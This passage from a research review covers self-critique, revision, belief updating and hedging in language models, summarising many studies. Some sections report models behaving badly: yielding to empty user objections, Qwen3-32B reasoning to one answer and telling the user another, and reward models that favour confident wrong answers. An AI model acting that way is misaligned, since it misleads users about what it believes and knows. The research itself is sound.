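- **Request a rewrite without a critique.** The experimenter asks only for a better answer, and the model never writes a criticism.

If the assistant says "closed" equally often in every version, the worry about winter hours didn't cause the revision. Each version needs many runs because the answers vary.

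Over many questions, the comparison shows how much of the benefit comes from the criticism. If a model repaired 30 of 100 errors after its own critique, 24 after a general hint and 22 when it just rewrote the answer, another attempt would be enough to explain 22 of the 30 repairs. Only six, the difference between 30 and 24, would depend on the critique's specific content.

A revision can faithfully follow a criticism and still make the answer worse. A model that accepts every criticism, sound or not, turns many correct answers into wrong ones, much as a model does when it gives in to an insistent user. A thorough test therefore also includes false criticisms of correct answers, which the model should reject.

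Researchers have begun to compare how models perform with and without a critique. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cuts a model's wrong solution short and compares how the model continues with a critique, with a generic hint and with neither. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) measures a critic's benefit by subtracting the score of a system that rewrites without feedback, which excludes any gain from the extra attempt itself.

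### When rewriting does as well as criticism

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested rewriting without a critique, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative.

| How the model answered | Truthful and informative |
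|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 73.0% |
| Answer, critique, revision | 73.5% |
| Answer, then a rewrite without a critique | 73.5% |

The critique did not raise the average score. With only 200 questions, the test could have missed a real difference of a few points, and the two methods may have improved different answers. But anyone who compared only the first answers with the revisions would have credited the critique with a 12.5-point gain.

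On all 817 questions, with another revision prompt, the gain from self-critique was only 3.1 points, and it depended on the judge. Sun had two more models judge the same answers. Qwen-235B's marks showed a gain of 2.7 points, but GPT-6 Astra's showed a loss of 3.9. The marks differed mostly on revisions longer than the first answer. For these, the first judge's marks rose by 7.1 points and GPT-6 Astra's fell by 7.4. No judge's marks changed significantly for shorter revisions.

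The revisions also had twice the token limit of the first answers. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Some of the apparent benefit of self-critique may therefore come from having room to finish. No people judged the answers, so it is unclear which model marked the longer revisions correctly.

Better criticism can improve revisions. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small model called software functions, then edited its calls after feedback from a critic. Its accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a specially trained critic than with none, and 2.0 points higher than with the same critic before that training. The 2.0-point gain better measures the effect of improved criticism, because in that comparison the model always received feedback and could edit its calls.

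### People and models revising under the same conditions

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* whether people do any better. Paid online workers and five language models answered questions, then saw an earlier answer again and decided, with no new information, whether to keep or change it. One task was to guess a film review's star rating from its text. Another was to choose which of four explanations best fitted a given answer to a mathematics problem. A third was about the timing of events.

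| Who revised | Film ratings: mean squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics: accuracy | Timing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
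| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |

People improved on all three tasks, while the models got worse at film ratings and hardly changed on the others. The film ratings are a weak comparison because people started with larger errors and had more room to improve. In mathematics, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started level, and people gained 5 points while Claude lost 1.4.

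Part of the models' decline comes from the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less, and the decline shrank but didn't disappear. The five models are now old, but two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, followed the same general pattern. The human participants were not experts, and only about 10 to 15 worked on each task, so they may not represent human revisers in general.

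Tao and colleagues express the effect of revision as an information gain of log₂(p₂/p₁) bits, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model answers correctly before and after revision. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is a gain of 0.26 bits, and a fall from 80 to 75 per cent is a loss of 0.09 bits. They acknowledge that this restates the change in accuracy on a common scale. They also argue that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer, so a model that reconsiders is only generating another answer.

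That argument holds for a perfect reasoner, who would already have drawn everything relevant from the question. But someone who uses only part of what they know at the first attempt could improve by reconsidering. The people in the experiment improved, even though they had no outside information either. The results show that these models gained little from reconsidering, but don't rule out that other models could gain more.

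### Measuring fault-finding and repair separately

Tao and colleagues checked whether the models had at least found their errors. In mathematics, each model changed its wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as its right ones, so the models had some ability to find errors. With film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

To measure only how well the models repaired errors, they then told each model whether its mathematics answer was right. A model that rules out its wrong answer and guesses among the other three should be right 33 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41 per cent of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as guessing, and Llama and Mistral repaired only 17 per cent. When told that an answer was right, the models kept it at least 97 per cent of the time. For the weaker models, much of the benefit of feedback came from not changing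 right answers to wrong ones.

Current models are much better at fixing errors when the feedback states exactly what is wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write text that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. A program listed every remaining violation, and the models had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0 per cent.

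Better first drafts don't explain all of these differences. When several small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others. This kind of repair is close to solved for the strongest models. But the program found all the faults, and the models didn't have to judge whether a claim was true.

Studies that use one model to review another's work also try to separate the ability to critique from the ability to revise. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), different reviewers judge the same solution, and the model that wrote it revises once if a reviewer rejects it. The paper reports that a more capable reviewer is better at choosing which solutions to reject but doesn't make the repairs better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) scores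 the quality of a critique, how closely the revision follows it and how much the answer improves. Its experiments vary the critic with the reviser fixed, then vary the reviser with the critic fixed. Separate scores are useful because a model may be unable to act on a valid, specific critique.

Training a model to criticise doesn't guarantee that it can find faults in its finished work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a programming model for judging solutions correctly, which improved the programs the model wrote at the first attempt. It then had the model write 10 programs for each problem, judge each one 64 times and submit the one with the most favourable verdicts, but this brought no improvement. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, training the model to check solutions seems to have helped it get answers right the first time rather than correct them later.

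### Corrections that never appear in the text

Models can also correct an error without writing any criticism. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of thought of four reasoning models. In one case, the slip led to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake. Three of the models did this on 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K problems, and corrected the slip openly on fewer than 6 per cent. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected itself openly.

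The models might have remembered the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problems again. Phan and colleagues tested for memory with new, unpublished problems. They also hid the question, so the models had only the faulty reasoning to work from. The models still made silent corrections in both tests.

They then looked for the cause inside the models. They took the average difference in internal activity between runs in which a model silently corrected a slip and normal runs with correct reasoning, and called it the "critique vector". Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activity raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems with inserted slips from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 per cent. Adding it also made all four models better at finding errors in written solutions to mathematics problems. This is good evidence of an internal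 process that helps detect errors and influences the answer. On problems without inserted slips, however, adding the vector produced mostly small gains, and sometimes none.

Tsui found a related difference in models' internal states between text in the user's message and text in the model's own reply. Shifting two models' internal states towards the pattern for the user's text made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it seems to work by a largely separate mechanism.

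Silent corrections are much rarer for errors that models make themselves. When no slips were inserted, Phan and colleagues found wrong reasoning followed by a right answer on at most 1.9 per cent of problems. This understates how often the models recovered, because they reasoned correctly on most problems. Among problems where the reasoning was wrong, the highest rate was about 11 per cent, for an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One likely reason models correct inserted slips more often is that an inserted slip conflicts with what the model would have written, while its own errors come from the same knowledge and habits it uses to check them.

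## When a change of confidence is a response to evidence

A model that reconsiders an answer may keep it but become more or less confident in it. It is hard to tell from a single case whether the change was justified, because a model that becomes more confident may have found a good argument or may only have repeated itself. But Bayes' rule limits how justified changes can be distributed over many cases, and researchers can check whether a model's changes fit those limits without knowing the right answers.

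### Why a rational update is unpredictable

In the library example, the assistant's two possible posteriors averaged 70 per cent, the same as its prior. Counting outcomes across 100 similar towns shows why. The library is open on Sundays in 70 of them and closed in 30. With the earlier figures, the calendar lists a Sunday event at 49 of the open libraries and 3 of the closed ones.

| What the calendar shows | Open libraries | Closed libraries | Confidence in "open" after checking |
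|---|---|---|---|
| A Sunday event | 49 | 3 | 49/52 = 94% |
| No Sunday event | 21 | 27 | 21/48 = 44% |

In the average, (52 × 49/52 + 48 × 21/48) / 100, the row totals cancel and leave the number of open libraries, which looking at a calendar can't alter. The same cancellation works for any hypothesis H and any set of possible results e:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The left side is the expected posterior and the right side is the prior. Their equality is called the martingale property. It means people or models who follow Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of their next update, though they may be able to predict its size. For example, someone who has already seen nearly all the evidence can expect the next change to be small.

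The average here uses the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose it gives each library a 70 per cent chance of being open, but only half are open. Its average confidence will fall to about 64 per cent once it checks the calendars, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. An observer who knew the starting figure was too high could have predicted the fall.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned this property into a measurement. They recorded a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

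change in belief = β₁ × prior belief + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more than beliefs that start low, a pattern called belief entrenchment. If it is negative, high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones. For a Bayesian with a well-calibrated prior, the score should be zero on average.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions covered forecasts from sites such as Metaculus, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some runs had a system prompt telling the model to argue only for its existing belief, some had one telling it to consider that it might be wrong, and some had none. GPT-4o, acting as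 a judge, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step, so the study measured the beliefs the models expressed.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 were significantly above zero. The average score was 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt, so telling models to question themselves made almost no difference. Entrenchment was weaker in forecasting (0.037) than on r/ChangeMyView (0.103). When models debated forecasts with a copy of themselves, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

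A slope of 0.075 is small for one step, since a belief of 0.9 would rise by only 0.03 more than a belief of 0.5. But the scores are per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. If beliefs moved away from 0.5 at this rate for ten steps, a belief of 0.6 would end at about 0.71.

In forecasting, the set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than that. The association held when He and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the model and the prompt. They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but they did not run an experiment that changed entrenchment alone. Reasoning also still moved beliefs slightly towards the truth on average across all the set-ups. The study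 did not establish the same link for paper review.

### Bad updates that score zero, and good ones that don't

The score can be tested on imaginary models whose habits are known exactly. None of the four below pays any attention to evidence.

| What the model does | Change in belief | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 0 | 0 |
| Always subtracts 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Adds or subtracts 0.1 on a coin toss | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0 on average |
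| Moves halfway to 0.5 whenever questioned | 0.25 − 0.5 × prior | −0.5 |

The model that always subtracts 0.1 has completely predictable updates, but its score is zero because the change is the same for every prior. Its intercept β₀, which would be −0.1, reveals the bias. The model that never updates and the one that tosses a coin are harder to detect, because both satisfy the martingale property itself. To detect them, an observer has to compare their beliefs with the truth, or change the evidence and see whether they respond, as the reversed-evidence tests do. He and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score as a training objective, but a model that never updates would fully satisfy that objective if it were used alone.

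A score far from zero doesn't prove that the updates were wrong, either. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent to claims that are true 20 per cent of the time. It then finds conclusive evidence about each claim. Its average probability rises to 80 per cent in the first group and falls to 20 per cent in the second, which gives a score of +2 even though every update was correct. Underconfident first guesses therefore look like entrenchment, and overconfident ones look like overreaction. Some of the positive scores that He and colleagues found may come from models that start out underconfident.

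The way they measured belief adds another uncertainty. After each step of the model's reasoning, their prompt asked the judge for its own probability, as an independent observer. Part of the drift could therefore come from the judge being persuaded by a one-sided argument. GPT-4o's estimates correlated well with those of other models (0.75 to 0.78) and of two people (0.72 and 0.88), but they may all have been persuaded by the same things.

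The only three negative chain-of-thought scores are also puzzling. They all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment. The published average for paper review, 0.086, seems to have been calculated without their minus signs. With them, it is about 0.057.

### How measurement error lowers the score

Suppose a judge reads a prior as 0.8 when 0.7 would have been right. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.7, so the belief appears to have fallen. If the judge reads the prior as too low, the belief appears to rise. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that because of such errors a perfectly rational agent gets a negative score, which in a large sample approaches:

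−σ² / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the true prior beliefs and σ² is the variance of the reading errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is −0.01 / (0.0625 + 0.01), or about −0.14.

Akke and colleagues simulated a rational agent, added noise to its beliefs, and got a score of −0.035. Their correction compares the latest change in belief with the reading just before the two that make up that change. The error in that earlier reading is independent of the errors in the other two, so the noise no longer biases the score. The corrected score was 0.002.

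If the errors at different steps are independent, noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the true slopes may be steeper. But their judge filled in the beliefs for a whole chain of reasoning at once, so the errors may not be independent.

With the correction, Akke and colleagues still found negative scores for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments in chemistry and protein design, saw the results, and chose again. A judge read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe. These beliefs shifted more in response to new data than a rational agent's would, especially after the first batch. An overconfident first guess could produce the same pattern but is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the models also overreacted at every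 later step, and even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless categories.

Akke and colleagues supplied a batch of results at every step, whereas He and colleagues supplied no new evidence while their models reasoned. Models may therefore become more confident in a view they already hold when they reason without new evidence, and then revise their confidence too much when they receive data. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

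### Stubborn and easily swayed at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both errors in the same model. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. Because Gemma was told the accuracy, the researchers could calculate how confident it should be in each answer after the advice. If Gemma is 80 per cent sure and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 per cent.

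Advice against Gemma's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while advice in favour changed it 1.1 times as much. An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer and its initial confidence was below about 77 per cent, it switched answers more than half the time after such advice.

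Yet seeing its own first answer made Gemma more confident. When Gemma could see that answer and received no advice, its confidence was on average 0.21 above the correct value, and it never changed its answer. When it could see the answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its confidence was on average only 0.09 too high. A test that used only this condition would have made Gemma look nearly rational. Kumaran and colleagues also found both errors in GPT-4o, though newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemma.

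### When a user objects without giving a reason

An objection can be weak evidence even if the user gives no reason for it. Suppose users object to 20 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. An objection is then twice as likely when the answer is wrong, so it should lower the library assistant's confidence from 70 to about 54 per cent. But if a user asks "are you sure?" after every answer, the question gives no information about whether a particular answer is right, and the assistant's confidence should stay at 70 per cent.

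Researchers call a model sycophantic when it defers to its user at the expense of accuracy. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, measured how sycophancy affects confidence in five Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon. Each model judged whether a piece of code met a list of requirements, and then a simulated user complained without saying what had failed. The models' confidence fell about as much for requirements the code met as for those it didn't, and the strongest models' confidence fell more for the ones it met. They also reversed 12.2 per cent of their judgments about requirements the code met.

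One explanation for why models defer to users is that training has rewarded them for getting the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this by telling four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim moved the answers about equally in both cases. The same claim had much more effect when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, and the effect grew with the source's stated accuracy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deferring to users is part of a general tendency to update on whatever appears in the conversation and to give unsupported claims too much weight.

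Not every study finds that models give more weight to better-supported claims. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. It reports that they adopted a wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when it was simply stated, 45 per cent when it came with an appeal to authority, and 40 per cent when it came with an appeal to what most people think. The models often changed their reasoning as well as their answer.

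A model can also change its answer even when its reasoning still supports the original one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged them eight times in a row without giving any new evidence. One question was about where tonsillar tissue is found in the body. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again in its chain of thought, concluded that its original answer, C, was correct, and then told the user that the answer was D.

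Li and colleagues looked at the first time Qwen3-32B abandoned each correct answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50.7 and 50.0 per cent of these cases. With the reasoning mode turned off, the figures were 12.8 and 14.6 per cent, based on whatever working the model wrote in its reply. They infer that a separate reasoning channel creates the gap between reasoning and answer.

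On the first set of questions, turning reasoning on cut the share of correct answers that Qwen3-32B abandoned from 30 to 12 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the share of abandoned answers whose working was still right shows that such cases rose only from about 4 to 6 per cent of all correct answers, while the other cases fell from about 26 to 6 per cent. Reasoning mostly protected the model, and cases with correct working make up half of the remaining failures largely because the other kind became much rarer. The evidence from other models is thin. GPT-OSS-20B had a similar share, 53 per cent, on the second set, but it abandoned only 17 answers there.

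These cases are a problem for any measure of belief that uses only the reasoning. A judge would see a steady belief in C, even though the user received D. Automatically changing the answer to match the reasoning is not a simple fix, because accuracy fell on both sets when Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to fit the conclusion of its chain of thought.

### Why a test needs both sound and empty challenges

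If a study uses only empty objections, a model that never changes its answer scores best, and if it uses only valid corrections, a model that always accepts them does. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore defines good behaviour by two conditions. Pressure independence means that, given the same context, a model's answers to a question have the same probabilities with and without pressure from an authority. Evidence responsiveness means that those probabilities change when the evidence in the context changes.

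The second condition does not restrict the direction or size of the change, so a model that always moved the wrong way would meet it. Bayes' rule determines both. In the library example, an experimenter could run the assistant four times, with and without the empty calendar, and in each case with and without a user who asks "are you sure?" about everything. Its confidence that the library is open should be 44 per cent in both runs with the calendar and 70 per cent in both runs without it.

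For tests that record only whether work is right before and after a challenge, Bui uses balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = [(1 − share of right work spoiled after mistaken criticism) + share of wrong work fixed after valid criticism] / 2

Suppose a model gives way to every challenge with the same probability q, and that giving way to a valid challenge always fixes the error. Its balanced accuracy is (1 − q + q) / 2, or 50 per cent, so making it more or less likely to give way overall doesn't change the result. It can do better only by distinguishing valid challenges from invalid ones.

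Models that are good at resisting users' suggestions often resist good evidence too. On questions where half of the suggested answers were right, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27 per cent, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98 per cent. System prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

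Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, challenged correct answers with a bare "are you sure?" and a wrong alternative, and wrong answers with a reference note supporting the right one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, it then gave way to pressure without evidence 33 percentage points less often, which would look like a success if measured alone, but it also corrected its errors 54 points less often when it saw the note.

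Training on both kinds of challenge can avoid the trade-off. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model this way, it gave way to pressure 26 points less often on those questions and used the notes slightly more. But across four models and four sets of questions, this joint training often failed to improve both abilities at once.

Bui's remedy, Thinking-in-Bets, needs no training. Before the model reads the user's reply, it privately lists the main claims its work rests on, its confidence in each, and the checks that support them. If the user's complaint is vague and the model was confident, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the model investigates and changes only the claims that no longer hold up.

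In a test on finished reports and calculations, the five Gemini models spoiled 54.7 per cent of the sound drafts after mistaken criticism. When they wrote the list before reading the criticism, they spoiled 12.0 per cent. When they wrote the same list afterwards, they spoiled 45.3 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on writing it first. With the list, they fixed 23 of the 25 flawed drafts after valid criticism, compared with 24 without it.

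In the code-judging test, the share of correct judgments that models reversed fell from 12.2 to 0.02 per cent, but every complaint in the test was empty, so a model that ignored them all would have done just as well. A harder test used 476 exam questions, half with misleading hints and half with valid ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 69 to 76 per cent with the list, and to 73 per cent with a plain instruction to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence. For the three other models tested, the list beat the plain instruction by less than one percentage point.

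Results were more uneven when mistaken complaints and valid bug reports arrived while the models were still writing code. In these sessions, a model made the list only when it was unsure of its work. Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74 per cent of the real bugs users reported, up from 52 per cent, but Gemini 3.6 Flash went from fixing half of them to none. The samples were small, and the users were simulated. Their mistaken complaints were usually brief and vague, whereas a real user may make a valid point and a mistaken one in the same message.

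## Telling real doubt from routine caveats

A model that gets a vague complaint can keep its answer and add that it may be mistaken. Whether this caveat means anything depends on how often the model adds it to wrong answers compared with right ones, so nobody can tell from a single reply.

### How much a caveat tells the reader

The two rates give a likelihood ratio:

Informativeness of a caveat = P(caveat | answer wrong) / P(caveat | answer right)

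By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a caveat should multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by the caveat's rate among wrong answers divided by its rate among right answers. A routine caveat is equally common in both, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, so the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. One version of the model adds a caveat to 90 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Another version adds a caveat to 20 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

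| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat on 90% of everything: with it | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Caveat on 90% of everything: without it | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Caveat on 20% of right, 80% of wrong: with it | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Caveat on 20% of right, 80% of wrong: without it | 64 | 4 | 94% |

An answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right with or without the blanket caveat. The selective caveat is four times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one, so an answer that carries it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. An answer without it is right 94 per cent of the time.

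This matters to a user who has time to check only some answers. If she checks every answer that carries the selective caveat, she makes 32 checks and catches 16 of the 20 errors. With the blanket caveat, she makes 90 checks and catches 18. If she checked 32 answers at random, she would catch about six.

A caveat with a good ratio can still be of little use if it is rare. If a model adds one to 1 per cent of its right answers and 4 per cent of its wrong ones, the ratio is again 4, but answers without the caveat are right only 80.5 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report a measure that uses both rates, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the blanket caveat, 0.8 for the selective one and 0.515 for the rare one.

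### Caveats that models add unprompted

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered 142 factual questions, both in full and with the key reference missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then rated the wording of the answers.

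The models hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. If a model that is right 80 per cent of the time hedged at these rates, about 64 per cent of its hedged answers and 83 per cent of its unhedged answers would be right. Hedges are therefore worth noticing, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had none.

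The incomplete questions are a harder test because answering one requires guessing what the user meant. The models responded with a request for clarification 33.7 per cent of the time. When they answered instead, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for complete questions. On complete questions, they hedged 22.3 per cent of wrong answers and 8.2 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. On incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3 per cent of wrong answers and 16.4 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. The hedges were therefore less informative on the questions that required more guessing. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions named the missing context or the assumption the model had made.

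Some of the weakness may come from the set-up. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and were told to answer concisely. The rating scale also grouped words such as "likely" with plain statements, so it missed some mild doubt. But *MRI-Eval* (2026), which used 5,460 free-text answers to technical questions about MRI scanners, found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance for all four models it analysed.

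### Asking a model "could you be wrong?"

If models seldom volunteer useful doubts, a user can ask for them. Hills tried this with ChatGPT-4o in July 2025 by asking "could you be wrong?" after its first answer, and he reports three demonstrations.

In one, he gave the model 14 words and told it to assign each to "Sara" or "John", with no further text. It gave Sara all seven words about home and family, and John all seven about work. After the follow-up, the model wrote that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

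Another used a multiple-choice question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". The Glianorex is an imaginary organ that other researchers used to test whether models admit ignorance. One option was "I don't know or cannot answer", but the model chose a patient profile and justified it by analogy with real medicine. After the follow-up, it wrote that the disorder seemed to be hypothetical or fictional. It did the same with a disease Hills had made up himself, so it was probably not just recalling the Glianorex from its training data.

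For the last demonstration, Hills asked about the "too much choice effect", the idea that people choose less readily, or less happily, when they have more options. The model described the effect and a famous experiment with jam, but left out a review that found an average effect of almost zero across 50 experiments. In response to the follow-up, the model mentioned failed replications and the possibility that journals had favoured positive results.

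Hills ran each case more than ten times and got similar replies each time. He also got comparable results with three other models. The follow-up brought out relevant information that the first answers lacked.

However, all three demonstrations began with an answer that Hills had reason to think was biased, mistaken or incomplete, and none used a sound answer as a control. They show that the model replies "yes, I could be wrong" to nearly every flawed answer, but not how often it does so for sound ones. If that rate is also close to 100 per cent, the ratio of the two rates is about 1 and the "yes" is a routine caveat. If it is 25 per cent, the ratio is about 4, meaning the model is four times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is flawed.

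The first seems more likely. The literal answer to "could you be wrong?" is "yes" for almost any factual claim, true or false. Hills expects that a model may reply with only "yes, I could be wrong", and advises the user to then ask for all the ways it could be wrong. He also recommends repeating the question to get more criticisms. When he did this with a moral dilemma, the model eventually named omission bias, the tendency to prefer harmful inaction to harmful action, which earlier research had found in answers to such dilemmas. But it also named many other biases, and a user who didn't already know the right one could not have picked it out of the list.

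An experimenter could easily run the missing control by asking the same follow-up after 30 sound answers on different subjects, including real diseases and well-replicated effects. If the model never replied "yes", the true rate of "yes" replies to sound answers would probably be below about 10 per cent. The experimenter should also compare what the model says after "yes". A model might admit possible error every time but call a disease fictional only when it is, in which case only the specific remark would be informative. Specific remarks also give the user something to look up. Hills's question is therefore a sensible way to find points to check, but his demonstrations do not show that it can detect errors.

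### How training shapes hedging

How much a model hedges may depend largely on preference training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so assistants learn to assert things whether or not they know them.

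Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for this bias. They took right and wrong answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. In their view, a good reward model should score the four kinds of answer in this order:

direct and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the correct order. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Training an assistant on such scores would tend to remove hedges from both its right and wrong answers.

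Preference training can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that answers questions about images, before and after training on preferences derived from another language model's ratings. Across three tests, its uses of "appears to be" and similar phrases rose from 798 to 1,681, and "seems to be" rose from 100 to 407. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model became more sensitive to hedging after training on pairs in which the preferred answer hedged more. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer, and many had exclamation marks, so these differences could also have changed its scores.

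Whether a model hedges more or less after such training seems to depend on the preferences of the people who labelled the pairs. Neither change makes the hedges informative. A flat penalty for hedging pushes both rates in the ratio towards zero, and a flat bonus pushes both towards 100 per cent. Fein and colleagues instead propose ranking right answers higher without a hedge and wrong answers higher with one, so a model does best by hedging where it expects to be wrong.

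They also moved reward models towards that order by finding and removing a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers above hedged ones where they had distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, and did the reverse where they had ranked the wrong answer higher.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that an early version listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. Read on its own, that instruction allows routine caveats, since a model could follow it by hedging every answer.

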